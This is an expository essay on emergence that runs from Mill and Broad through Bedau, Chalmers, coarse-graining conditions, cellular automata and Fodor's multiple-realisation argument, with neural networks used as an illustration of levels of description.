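# Emergence: how a capability can be a cause at one level of description and have no name at the level below

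## What emergence means, in its weak and strong forms

Emergence is a relation between a whole and its parts. A system can consist of nothing but its parts and still have properties, or follow regularities, that the theory of the parts has no terms for. One example is a computer program that crashes because it divided by zero. Suppose the program calculates average speeds by dividing distance by time, and a user enters a trip that took no time. The processor signals an error when it gets zero as the divisor, and the operating system shuts the program down.

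Suppose also that an engineer had a record of the voltage at every point on the chip, from the keystroke to the crash. With the circuit diagram, the laws of electronics and enough patience, a person could calculate each moment of that record from the moment before. The record includes the crash as a long run of high and low voltages, but no part of it is labelled "division" or "zero", and the laws of electronics contain neither concept. The engineer couldn't attach those words to one pattern of voltages either, because a different make of processor could run the same program, and crash for the same reason, with quite different voltages. A programmer who learns that the divisor was zero knows which line to fix, while someone with only the voltages would have to work out the problem again for every chip.

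Claims of emergence always have two parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* calls dependence and autonomy. The crash depends on the voltages because it could not happen without them. It is autonomous in that a programmer can describe, predict and prevent it without knowing what the voltages were. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau points out that combining dependence with autonomy at best suggests that a whole gets something from nothing, and at worst is a contradiction. A theory of emergence therefore has to specify a kind of dependence and a kind of autonomy that one thing can have together.

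### Levels, states and supervenience

A level of description is a set of variables for a system and the rules for how those variables change. In a computer, voltages and circuit laws make up one level, and numbers and instructions make up another. A physicist can describe a gas by listing the position and velocity of each molecule or by giving its temperature and pressure. Rizi (2026) stresses in *What is emergence, after all?* that a single molecule has no temperature, because temperature comes from averaging over a great many molecules.

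The microstate is the full description of a system at the lower level, and the macrostate is its description at the higher level. Each macrostate corresponds to very many microstates. For example, the molecules of a gas at 20 °C could be in any of an enormous number of arrangements. Physicists call the many-to-one map from microstates to macrostates coarse-graining.

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, also has levels. At the lower level, it uses arithmetic to turn one list of numbers into another. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The numbers that pass between layers are called activations. Training sets the weights automatically through many small adjustments. After that the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations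 change with every input. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and record every activation, much as the engineer recorded every voltage. No number in the file is labeled "can translate French", which describes the network at a different level.

Philosophers say that higher-level properties depend, or supervene, on lower-level ones when nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower level. For example, if the voltages in two computers match throughout, the program has crashed on both or on neither. The reverse does not hold, since the program can crash on both computers even when their voltages differ.

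In *Emergent Properties*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) argues that the dependence of macrostates on microstates is a simpler idea than the philosophical literature makes it look. If a microstate can never go with two different macrostates, then the macrostate is a mathematical function of the microstate. In Shalizi's view, reductionists never asked for more than such a function.

The proof is sound, but people on opposite sides of the debate can accept it, because microstates can determine macrostates for different reasons. The fact that a program crashed follows from the voltages, the circuit diagram and the meaning of "crash", without any further law of nature. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, holds that conscious experience also supervenes on the state of the brain, but only because an additional law of nature connects the two. Without that law,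 the same brain might have no experience. Supervenience therefore leaves open whether anything beyond the lower level is needed.

### From Mill to Anderson

Mill discussed emergence before it had that name, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843) about how several causes act together to produce one effect. Sometimes the joint effect is the sum of what each cause would have done alone, as when two forces pull on a body and it moves as their vector sum predicts. Mill called the laws of such cases homopathic. Chemistry seemed to work differently. The survey article *Emergence* gives the example of zinc and hydrogen chloride, which react to form hydrogen and zinc chloride, a compound with properties that neither starting substance has. Mill called the laws of these non-additive effects heteropathic, and held that they supplement the laws of the parts without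 overruling them. In 1875 George Henry Lewes introduced the terms that lasted, calling additive effects, such as the weight of a body made of several pieces, "resultant" and the others "emergent".

The English philosopher C. D. Broad gave the most careful version fifty years later, in *The mind and its place in nature* (1925). Broad considered a whole whose parts A, B and C stand in some arrangement R. He called its characteristic properties emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in other wholes. His example was silver chloride. Whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right proportions and structure, the result has the properties of silver chloride, and nothing else has them. In that sense the elements completely determine the compound. Yet, as far as Broad knew, a chemist could not learn what silver chloride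 is like by studying silver, chlorine or their other compounds, and had to examine a sample. By contrast, someone who had never seen a clock could predict its behaviour from its construction and the general laws of springs and rigid bodies.

Broad distinguished emergence from mere difficulty. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can perceive atoms directly and do calculations of any length. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can deduce everything about ammonia's structure and solubility without a sample, but if chemistry is emergent, it needs to examine one, as a chemist does. In either case, Broad thought, the archangel could not deduce what ammonia smells like. It could work out the changes in the nose and the olfactory nerves, but not that a smell would accompany them, let alone that particular smell.

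Broad's timing was unlucky, because from the late 1920s quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonding. By 1929 Paul Dirac could write that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known and that the only remaining difficulty was solving the equations. Molecular biology later weakened the idea that life is emergent in Broad's sense, too. Broad had held that evidence should decide whether a given chemical law was emergent, and the evidence went against emergence. This is a good reason to be cautious about arguing that nobody could deduce something because nobody has. Shalizi likewise says that the most anyone can report is a failure to deduce a property so far. But Broad's example of the smell of ammonia still has not been deduced from its chemistry, and most of the present-day case for strong emergence concerns examples like it.

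Interest in emergence returned in the 1970s. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted what he called the reductionist hypothesis, which holds that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws. He argued that this does not imply the constructionist hypothesis, which holds that a scientist could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe, and that scale and complexity make such a reconstruction unworkable in practice.

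An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. The nitrogen can tunnel through to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about thirty billion times a second. A lasting state must therefore be an equal mixture of both orientations, as symmetrical as the underlying laws. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride should flip in theory, but nobody has seen it do so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about forty atoms, can't reasonably be expected to flip. Sugar from living organisms always twists the same way and keeps that twist, even though the laws favour neither direction. The same laws govern ammonia and sugar, but the sugar molecule is big enough to have a lasting direction of twist.

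Anderson also cites the history of superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it thirty years before they did so. The delay shows that construction is hard, and in this case it took new concepts as well as more calculation. It does not show that construction is impossible, since physicists did find an explanation, and it was consistent with the laws they already knew.

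### Weak emergence

Defining emergence as a whole having properties its parts lack is too broad to be much use. Chalmers remarks that filing cabinets and decks of cards would qualify. Bedau calls this "nominal" emergence in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* and gives the example of a circle. A single point has no shape, so only the whole can be a circle, but anyone told that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre can conclude at once that the figure is a circle.

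Bedau's stricter 1997 definition of weak emergence applies to a system S whose parts change according to a rule D, the microdynamic. A macrostate P of S is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive P from D and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. For a closed system with a deterministic rule, the external conditions are just its starting state; otherwise they also include whatever enters from outside and any chance events. Simulating means applying D one step at a time, so the work grows with how far ahead one wants to know, and no formula gives the later state directly.

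The standard illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a live cell survives if two or three were. Some patterns are easy to predict. The glider, a shape of five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so we can tell without running the game that it will move a million cells in four million steps on an otherwise empty grid. The R pentomino also starts with five live cells, but it grows, throws off gliders and debris, and settles after 1,103 steps into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, people could discover this only by running the game.

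Bedau supports the definition with a theorem: because players can build a universal computer out of Life patterns, no general procedure can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilise. The theorem does not rule out a shortcut for the R pentomino in particular, so the qualifier "as far as anyone knew" matters, and the most famous example depends on nobody having found one. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes another complaint to Wilson (2013), that a definition built on what one can derive must be about knowledge, not about the world. Bedau answers that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anybody has found them, and even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps to reach step 1,103.

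Chalmers, unlike Bedau, calls a higher-level phenomenon weakly emergent if it is "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain". Gliders meet this definition because nobody would guess them from the birth and death rules, but the motion of a lone glider doesn't meet Bedau's because it is too easy to derive. In notes from 1990 that the 2002 text reprints, Chalmers calls this kind of emergence "a psychological property" that depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to work out.

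Defining emergence by surprise is a weakness if emergence is meant to be a fact about systems. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, object that whether something is unexpected is a matter of individual judgment, and they set out to classify kinds of emergence without appealing to surprise. Surprise also wears off. The fate of the R pentomino surprises nobody who has looked it up, but if it was weakly emergent in Bedau's sense before, it still is. Surprise is no better as a test for strong emergence. Everyone who has opened a bottle of ammonia expects the smell the next time, but on Broad's argument the archangel could not deduce it. Conversely, a glider may astonish a newcomer even though it follows from the rules in four easy steps.

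The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "weak emergence" more broadly, for any case in which the lower-level facts completely fix the higher-level ones but the higher-level description keeps some autonomy. The crashing program is weakly emergent in this sense, but whether it meets Bedau's stricter test depends on the program. If the code divides by a constant zero, it fails the test, because anyone can predict the crash by reading the code. If the divisor is the result of a million rounds of calculation with no shortcut through them, it passes, because someone has to run the program to find out. Chalmers was reluctant to count ordinary software because a programmer put the complexity in by hand, whereas in the Game of Life or a neural network complicated behaviour comes from simple units combined in simple ways. That is a fair point about what people find impressive, but the gap between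 voltages and "division" is the same whoever wrote the program.

### Strong emergence and the objection from physics

Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it "are not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain". The later published wording, which Closer to Truth quotes, adds that the phenomenon must arise from the low-level domain. Without this condition, any two unrelated subjects would be strongly emergent with respect to each other. If strong emergence exists, the basic laws of physics do not fix everything, and nature has further basic laws that apply only when matter is organised in a certain way.

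Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness, and offers two well-known arguments for it. The first is that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain could apparently not deduce what it is like to see red. The second is that it seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to this one in which nobody has any experience. He does not extend this view to chemistry, biology or economics. An unlimited intellect that knew where every atom was at every moment could work out where the molecules were, even if it could not derive the laws of chemistry from the laws of atoms.

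The main objection to strong emergence comes from the success of physics. Quantum field theory, the most accurate theory of the electrons, quarks and photons in a brain, makes definite predictions about how any given state of them will change. Carroll and Parola argue that anyone who believes consciousness is strongly emergent must believe those predictions fail for electrons inside a brain. They allow that this is conceivable, but find it hard to imagine how the theory's general principles could fail there or what the correct theory would look like. Bedau had similarly complained in 1997 that irreducible powers of wholes would be "uncomfortably like magic", and that philosophers who cited science in support of them kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, which were by then about twenty-five years old.

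The best-known reply from strong emergentists is that the equations of physics are open-ended. Schrödinger's equation describes how a system changes given the forces or energies at work in it, but does not specify what all of those are. A force that appeared only in matter with the organisation of a brain would be one more input. Physicists have added forces before, including the weak nuclear force, when the evidence called for it. Strong emergence is therefore consistent with the form of physical law, though this does not show that such a force exists. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin, who made the point about open-endedness in 1992, wrote that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for one. A new force in the brain should make particles move in ways that the known forces do not explain, and nobody has reported that.

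Others argue that the evidence for physics doesn't justify the confidence behind this objection. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that experimenters have confirmed the fundamental laws only in small, carefully shielded systems, so extending them to everything is a leap. Robin Hendry has argued that molecular structure may be strongly emergent, citing isomers, which have the same constituents but different structures. Eric Scerri answers that a molecule's interaction with its surroundings may help to fix its structure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute as unresolved. These arguments make the objection less certain, but they give no positive reason to expect quantum field theory to fail in brains.

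The reply that escapes Carroll and Parola's objection is that consciousness may be a new quality that comes with certain brain states, by a law of its own, and has no effect on any particle. This view predicts nothing different about electrons, so every prediction of quantum field theory can be true and consciousness still not be deducible from it. But it also implies that a person's experience of pain plays no part in making them say that they are in pain, which many philosophers find unacceptable. Chalmers leaves open whether consciousness has effects of its own, and suggests quantum measurement as the most likely place to find them if it does.

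One can still defend the view that consciousness is a strongly emergent quality that has no effects. The idea of strongly emergent behaviour, in which wholes affect their parts in ways that physics does not predict, is coherent, but there is no good evidence for it. Such behaviour would also violate causal closure, the principle that every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.

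Computer programs and neural networks do not require strong emergence. Given a network's weights and an input, anyone with enough time could compute each activation and then the output, using multiplication, addition and a few simple functions. If the system picks its next word partly at random, the random draws count among Bedau's external conditions. A network's capabilities may be very hard to read off from the weights, but the arithmetic is enough to produce them, and one can study them without taking a side on consciousness. They are weakly emergent at most. Whether they also meet Bedau's stricter test varies by capability. A researcher who finds a compact procedure in the weights that predicts the outputs has found a shortcut, as there is for the glider. For other behaviours, running the network may be the only way to learn what it will do.

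## When a coarse description has laws of its own

Coarse-grainings are easy to invent, and most of them are useless. Someone could describe a gas by whether the number of molecules in the left half of its container is odd or even. That property supervenes on the molecules as strictly as temperature does. But knowing that the number is odd now doesn't help predict whether it will be odd a second later, because it switches between odd and even whenever a molecule crosses the middle. Temperature and pressure also leave out almost everything about the molecules, yet an engineer can use them to predict what the gas will do when a piston compresses it.

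Carroll and Parola point out that throwing away information about a system normally ruins prediction, so a summary that still allows prediction is a special case. Astronomers can predict the Earth's orbit without tracking individual particles, using the position and momentum of the centre of mass of each body in the solar system. If they kept the positions but threw away the momenta, they could no longer predict the orbit.

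### The condition for a good coarse-graining

We can predict a macrostate by letting the microstate evolve and then coarse-graining the result. We can also coarse-grain first and then apply a rule for macrostates. A coarse description has a law of its own when both routes always give the same answer. Write φ for one step of the microscopic evolution, π for the coarse-graining and ψ for the rule that takes one macrostate to the next. The condition is then

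π(φ(x)) = ψ(π(x)) for every microstate x.

Mathematicians say the two operations commute. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, reserve the word "level" for descriptions that meet this condition, at least approximately. If two microstates share a macrostate now but lead to different macrostates, no rule ψ can exist, because it would have to map one macrostate to two different ones.

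When a system changes at random, the condition applies to probabilities. Take a system with three states, a, b and c, which moves at each step with these probabilities:

| From | To a | To b | To c | To a or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b, after the change below | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

We can group a and b into one macrostate, G. Whether the system is in a or b, it stays in G with probability 0.7 and moves to c with probability 0.3, so G has a law of its own. From c, the system enters G with probability 0.5. The law for G also matches the detailed description over longer periods. Starting from a, the chance of being in c after two steps is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.36. The law for G gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5, which is also 0.36.

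No other pair works, because the probability of staying in the pair depends on which of its states the system is in. For b and c, it is 0.4 from b but 0.75 from c. For a and c, it is 0.5 from a but 0.75 from c. According to a theorem by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, which Atay and colleagues restate, a grouping works if and only if, for every pair of groups, all the states in one have the same total probability of moving into the other.

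If b's row is instead 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the system leaves G with probability 0.3 from a and 0.5 from b. The chance of leaving G then depends on whether the system is in a or b, which the coarse description omits. It also depends on the past. A system that started in a and has stayed in G for one step is now probably in b, and its chance of leaving has risen from 0.3 to about 0.44. If it started in b, its chance of leaving has fallen from 0.5 to 0.34.

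In this example, state c sends the system to a and b equally often, and the new numbers happen to preserve that balance for as long as the system stays in G. Someone who watched the system only after a visit to c would see it leave G with probability 0.4 at every step and could mistake this for a law, but the regularity would fail if somebody placed the system in a. For this reason, *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) defines the strict condition, called strong lumpability, so that the coarse law must hold for every starting distribution. *Software in the natural world* (2024) likewise distinguishes closure that depends on the system's long-run distribution from a more robust kind that does not, and calls levels with the robust kind software-like. The survey *Emergence* explains the comparison by noting that a programmer can reliably control a computer by changing its code, whatever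 the individual electrons are doing.

If c instead sent the system to a with probability 0.4 and to b with probability 0.1, the chance of leaving G would no longer stay at 0.4. It would be 0.34 on the first step after arrival and about 0.43 on the next. An observer could recover a law by expanding the macrostate to include the number of steps since arrival. Atay and colleagues note that coarse descriptions often need this kind of memory.

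Few real coarse-grainings meet the condition exactly. Atay and colleagues measure how far one falls short by the largest difference between the results of the two routes. In the altered example, if we assume that the system stays in G with probability 0.6, the probability we predict for the next step is off by at most 0.1. The difference can be tiny in systems with many parts. Rizi gives the relative fluctuation in a gas's temperature as about one over the square root of the number of molecules, which is 10% for a hundred molecules and one part in a hundred billion for 10²².

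To be useful, a coarse-graining must pass the test and also keep the differences that someone wants to predict. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) observes that putting every microstate into a single macrostate also passes. The resulting law, that the system will be in its only macrostate, is always true but gives no information.

### Simple maps and complicated maps

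Carroll and Parola build their classification of emergence on the commuting condition. Their Type 0, "featureless" emergence, requires only this condition. Their example is classical mechanics arising from quantum mechanics. A quantum state generally doesn't split into one piece per particle, but in the right circumstances the average positions and momenta approximately obey Newton's laws.

"Local" emergence, or Type 1, adds parts at both levels. Each larger part consists of particular smaller parts that interact closely, as a small volume of water consists of its molecules. In "nonlocal" emergence, or Type 2, a macrostate can depend on parts scattered through the whole system. For example, a treaty affects what governments do, but it isn't any particular cluster of particles. All of these are forms of weak emergence. "Augmented" emergence, or Type 3, is close to strong emergence because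 it introduces variables that the microstate does not fix, so one microstate can go with several macrostates.

Carroll and Parola also divide local emergence by how complicated the map is. They measure this by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A short program can print a billion zeros, but a program that prints a billion patternless digits must contain every digit. The map from molecules to temperature is simple, because it just averages the molecules' kinetic energy. They call such cases "direct" (Type 1a). They call emergence "incompressible" (Type 1b) when the map is little more than a list of which microstates belong to which macrostate, and they give the glider as an example.

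This distinction is meant to replace surprise with an objective property of the map, and it does so fairly well, although no general method can calculate the length of the shortest program. The glider is not the best illustration because, although it has no neat formula, the complete list contains only sixteen small pictures, four shapes for each of four directions of travel. The problem is more serious when the list is enormous.

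A coarse description can have its own laws even if nobody knows which grouping of states produces it. Kemeny and Snell's theorem can be used to test a grouping that someone has already proposed. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that the theorem is "not immediately useful" for finding a grouping that passes, and that a system can have several. Trying every grouping soon becomes impractical, since even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

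This problem is severe for researchers who study neural networks. They can read every weight, so they know φ completely, but they don't have π, the map from activations to whatever higher-level variables the network computes with. Somebody may guess π if it is simple, such as a weighted sum of some activations. If it is closer to a huge list, knowing every weight may help little, and even a test such as causal abstraction requires someone to propose a map first.

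### Why a magnet and a fluid can share a law

Physicists have found good coarse descriptions of many systems, and some of the resulting laws are the same for very different materials. Each atom in a magnet has a spin, which makes it a tiny magnet. The Ising model simplifies this to a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. At low temperatures most spins point the same way and the whole block is magnetic. Heat disturbs the alignment, and above a critical temperature the magnetisation is zero. Rizi puts this temperature at around 450 °C for a fridge magnet.

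Something similar happens to a liquid and its vapour. As their temperature and pressure rise together, their densities get closer, until the difference vanishes at a critical point, which for water is at about 374 °C and 218 times atmospheric pressure. If we divide space into small cells and write +1 for a cell that contains a molecule and −1 for an empty one, the molecules look like a grid of up and down spins, and the difference in density corresponds to the magnetisation. Close to the critical point, both quantities are proportional to roughly the 0.33 power of how far the temperature is below its critical value, so that exponent alone can't distinguish a magnet from a fluid. Physicists say that such systems belong to the same universality class.

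The renormalisation group explains why the Ising magnet and the fluid have the same exponent. A physicist replaces each two-by-two block of spins with one spin, chosen by majority vote with a rule for ties, and works out how the new spins must interact to behave as the blocks did. Repeating this gives a series of models at larger and larger scales. Some differences between the starting models, such as the exact form of the force between neighbours, shrink with every round. Others grow, notably the distance from the critical temperature. A system at its critical temperature approaches a fixed point, a model that further rounds leave unchanged. The magnet and the fluid approach the same fixed point, so the two share an exponent.

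Physicists can show which details affect the large-scale law and which don't. Those that matter include the number of dimensions, the symmetries and whether the forces are local. The theory of the parts explains why the law doesn't depend on most microscopic facts, so universality is a case of weak emergence. It applies near continuous transitions, where a quantity falls smoothly to zero, but not to water boiling in a kettle, where the density jumps.

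### Whether macrostates are real

One could accept all of this and still think macrostates are only a convenient way of talking. The question is easy to state for the Game of Life, because its rule is simple. Cells in Life never move but only switch on and off, and after a few steps a glider consists of different cells from the ones it started with. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether there are really gliders that move or only changing cells.

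Dennett considers pictures of 900 black or white dots. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture shows regular black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the stray dots takes fewer bits. With enough stray dots, this description is no shorter than the full list. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

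Gliders easily pass this test, and larger patterns can save far more calculation. Since players can build a universal computer in Life, they could in principle build one that plays chess. Dennett cites an estimate of about 10¹³ cells for a self-reproducing pattern that contains such a computer. It would need a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Someone who realised that such a pattern was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction would be riskier, because the program might play badly or stray debris might wreck the machine. Generalisations about gliders and chess players usually hold, but they have exceptions, unlike the rule for cells.

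Dennett accepts that people can find different patterns in the same data. He imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple pattern with many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated one with few. Both get rich, and there may be no fact about which of them has the right pattern. Millhouse (2021) complains that this makes it hard to tell how real Dennett thinks patterns are. Millhouse proposes that when a system genuinely has a pattern, a short program can translate the system's states into it. This rules out using a long table of translations to read a chess game into the flicker of an untuned television, since the table would be supplying the game. But it also counts against any macrostate whose map from the system's states is long and irregular, even one that obeys an exact law.

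I think realists have the stronger argument here because of the commuting condition. In the first three-state example, a and b leave their group at the same rate, and no change in anyone's interests could make grouping b with c work. People's purposes affect which successful groupings they use and how much error they accept.

### Predictable rules above unpredictable detail

The R pentomino illustrates a system without shortcuts, but some such systems can still be predicted at a coarser level. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, using the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours.

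They divided the row into blocks of N cells, assigned each possible block to a coarse state, and checked whether N steps of the original rule always gave exactly the same result as one step of some rule for the coarse states. By trying various block sizes and assignments, they found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black at the previous step. Large black regions therefore shrink steadily from the edges. If a small change to the starting row leaves every block's colour the same, it can alter the fine pattern over an ever-growing area without affecting the coarse picture.

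Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, uses rule 184 as a model of single-lane traffic, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is free. Grouping the spaces in pairs gives three coarse states, which roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

Bedau's definition of weak emergence applies to a macrostate. This matters because, as these results show, a coarse property of a system may be easy to predict without simulating every step, even when the exact arrangement of its cells is not.

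The evidence is weaker for systems that provably lack shortcuts. Among the elementary rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld had such a proof only for rule 110, not for rule 146. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but its predictable coarse version is trivial. The sequence white, black, white, black, white can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. If that sequence counts as black and every other block of five as white, the coarse picture turns white after one step and stays white. They found a better case in a universal automaton with fourteen states, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Its coarse version has four states and never changes, and it tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original. This result depended on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in parts of the rule that the design had left open.

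Their success rate was still far above chance. With blocks of two, they could reduce about a third of the elementary rules to two-colour versions. Only about one in 16 million random four-colour automata, which are formally the same kind of object, could be reduced this way. They attribute this to the block rule inheriting the short description of the cell rule, which gives it much more structure than a random rule. They conjecture that almost all cellular automata have coarse versions at a large enough scale, but they support this with numerical experiments, not a proof, and the conjecture counts trivial coarse versions.

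Israeli and Goldenfeld also don't know whether the sixteen rules for which they found no coarse version have none or only needed more computing power. The search grows quickly with block size, from 65,534 ways to sort blocks of four cells into two non-empty classes to more than four billion for blocks of five. Many of the other rules had several coarse versions. When they consider whether the system or the observer decides the macrostates, Israeli and Goldenfeld answer "it is both": the system determines which ones work, and the observer chooses among them.

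### Emergence as economy of description

Rizi generalises from cases like these to an economy-of-description view, in which emergence is present when a many-to-one map discards most of the microscopic detail and the remaining description still predicts the system's behaviour. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets a similar minimum requirement, using the example of fluid dynamics, which replaces the position and momentum of every molecule with a few bulk quantities. The paper adds that emergence doesn't require abrupt change. The economy-of-description view makes emergence testable and explains why engineers can build bridges without quantum field theory.

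It doesn't provide a way to find the map. Rizi calls the choice of variables a step of scientific discovery with no universal recipe. The renormalisation group is the closest thing to such a recipe, but Rizi warns that critical points are not the only source of emergence, and that the origin of life does not correspond neatly to a phase transition. For some models of many interacting particles, each step of the renormalisation is computable, but no algorithm can settle even basic questions about their large-scale behaviour.

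How economical a description is also depends on what someone wants to predict and how much error they will accept. A description of a gas that works well for designing an engine would be no use to someone tracking one radioactive molecule. Liu and Zhang therefore argue that a claim of emergence must name both the coarse-graining and the property it improves, such as predictive efficiency or effective information.

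Averages work well for a gas because its molecules are nearly identical and follow the same simple laws. A neural network is harder to describe this way because training adjusts each weight separately, using information from a complicated environment. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious structure "for free" in such a system, though it can still have large-scale properties that make the details unnecessary. To show that it does, they argue, researchers have to identify both the coarse properties and the microscopic mechanisms that produce them, because good performance on a task is not enough evidence.

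## Why higher-level kinds often have no lower-level translation

Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. A chemist can translate the terms of this rule. Baking soda is sodium bicarbonate, a sour taste indicates hydrogen ions, and the bubbles contain carbon dioxide. The rule then follows from the laws of chemical combination. Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* gives this as the simplest way for one science to reduce to another.

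Ernest Nagel had generalized the pattern into an account of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). In his account, a higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level one if its laws follow from the lower-level laws plus bridge laws, which connect the terms of the two theories. For example, one bridge law connects the temperature of a gas to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. A full set of bridge laws would translate between the levels by stating the coarse-graining map in lower-level terms.

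A higher-level kind can lack a physical translation even when every instance of it is physical. Every payment is a physical event, but that doesn't mean payments have anything physical in common. Token physicalism is the claim that every event is physical. Type physicalism is the stronger claim that every kind of event with its own laws is also a physical kind.

### Putnam's peg

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a peg and a board to argue that a physical account of a single event can be a poor explanation. As *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) describes the example, the board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole with one-inch sides. A cube with sides of 15/16 of an inch fits through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches. Someone could also list every particle in the peg and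 the board and calculate their paths. Putnam thought this calculation was either no explanation or a terrible one. The geometric explanation applies to any rigid peg of that size, while the calculation applies only to that one peg.

Sober replies that a long explanation is still an explanation. Unlike the peg's colour, the forces between its particles affect where it fits, because they keep it in shape. If different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, a chemist who finds out which carcinogen caused a patient's tumour explains something that "smoking causes cancer" leaves out. For Sober, the choice between a general explanation and a detailed one is a matter of taste. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, adds that the particle account also covers cases where the peg crumbles or the board breaks.

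The peg example shows why someone might prefer the higher-level explanation, but it isn't a case where translation fails. In a 1973 passage that Lugg quotes, Putnam had already accepted that one can deduce the peg's rigidity from its structure. He contrasted this with economics, since nobody could deduce the existence of capitalism from the structure of the brain. That is true, but it shows only that a physical description of an economy has to include more than brains.

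### Fodor's argument

In *Special Sciences* (1974), the philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general argument about the special sciences, which are all the sciences except basic physics. He starts with a law S1 → S2, meaning that S1 situations bring about S2 situations. Reducing this law to physics requires two physical kinds, P1 and P2, along with two bridge laws, S1 ↔ P1 and S2 ↔ P2, and an ordinary law of physics, P1 → P2.

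Fodor's example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two kinds of money have the same face value but one is worth more in itself, people hoard the more valuable kind, and it goes out of circulation. *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer 2009) cites Germany in the 1920s, where people hoarded gold after the government introduced large amounts of paper money.

The argument has four steps:

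1. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, so it has a true physical description.
2. Some exchanges involve strings of shell beads, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description of them all would be a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or". Since bridge laws are laws, the list would also have to include every form of money that is physically possible, even those that nobody has invented.
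3. Such a list is not a kind in physics.
4. "Monetary exchange" therefore has no bridge law, and Gresham's law does not reduce to physics.

By a kind, Fodor roughly means a property that appears in a science's laws. Many real properties are not kinds. For example, all sorts of things have the property of being carried by truck to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law of nature applies to them because they have it. Joining two kinds with "or" doesn't generally make a new kind either. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and another that friction causes heat. Fodor denies that it is also a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate production or heat, although that statement is true.

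Fodor says it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if money matched a physical kind, though he doesn't claim to have proved that it matches none. His account also explains how the laws of economics can have exceptions when those of basic physics have none. If one physical form of S1 does not lead to any form of S2, then the law S1 → S2 has an exception, but no law of physics does. In coarse-graining terms, the commuting condition fails for those microstates. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but then they would have no general law about money.

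### How common multiple realisation is

A higher-level property is multiply realised when different lower-level arrangements produce it. Money is a safe example, and so is computation, which Block notes can be electronic, mechanical or hydraulic. The evidence from psychology is weaker. Fodor said only that it was "entirely possible" that brains reach the same psychological result by many neurological means. Some reductionists now question the premise of multiple realisation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. Lawrence Shapiro denies that it is widespread in nature, as Rosenberg reports in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*.

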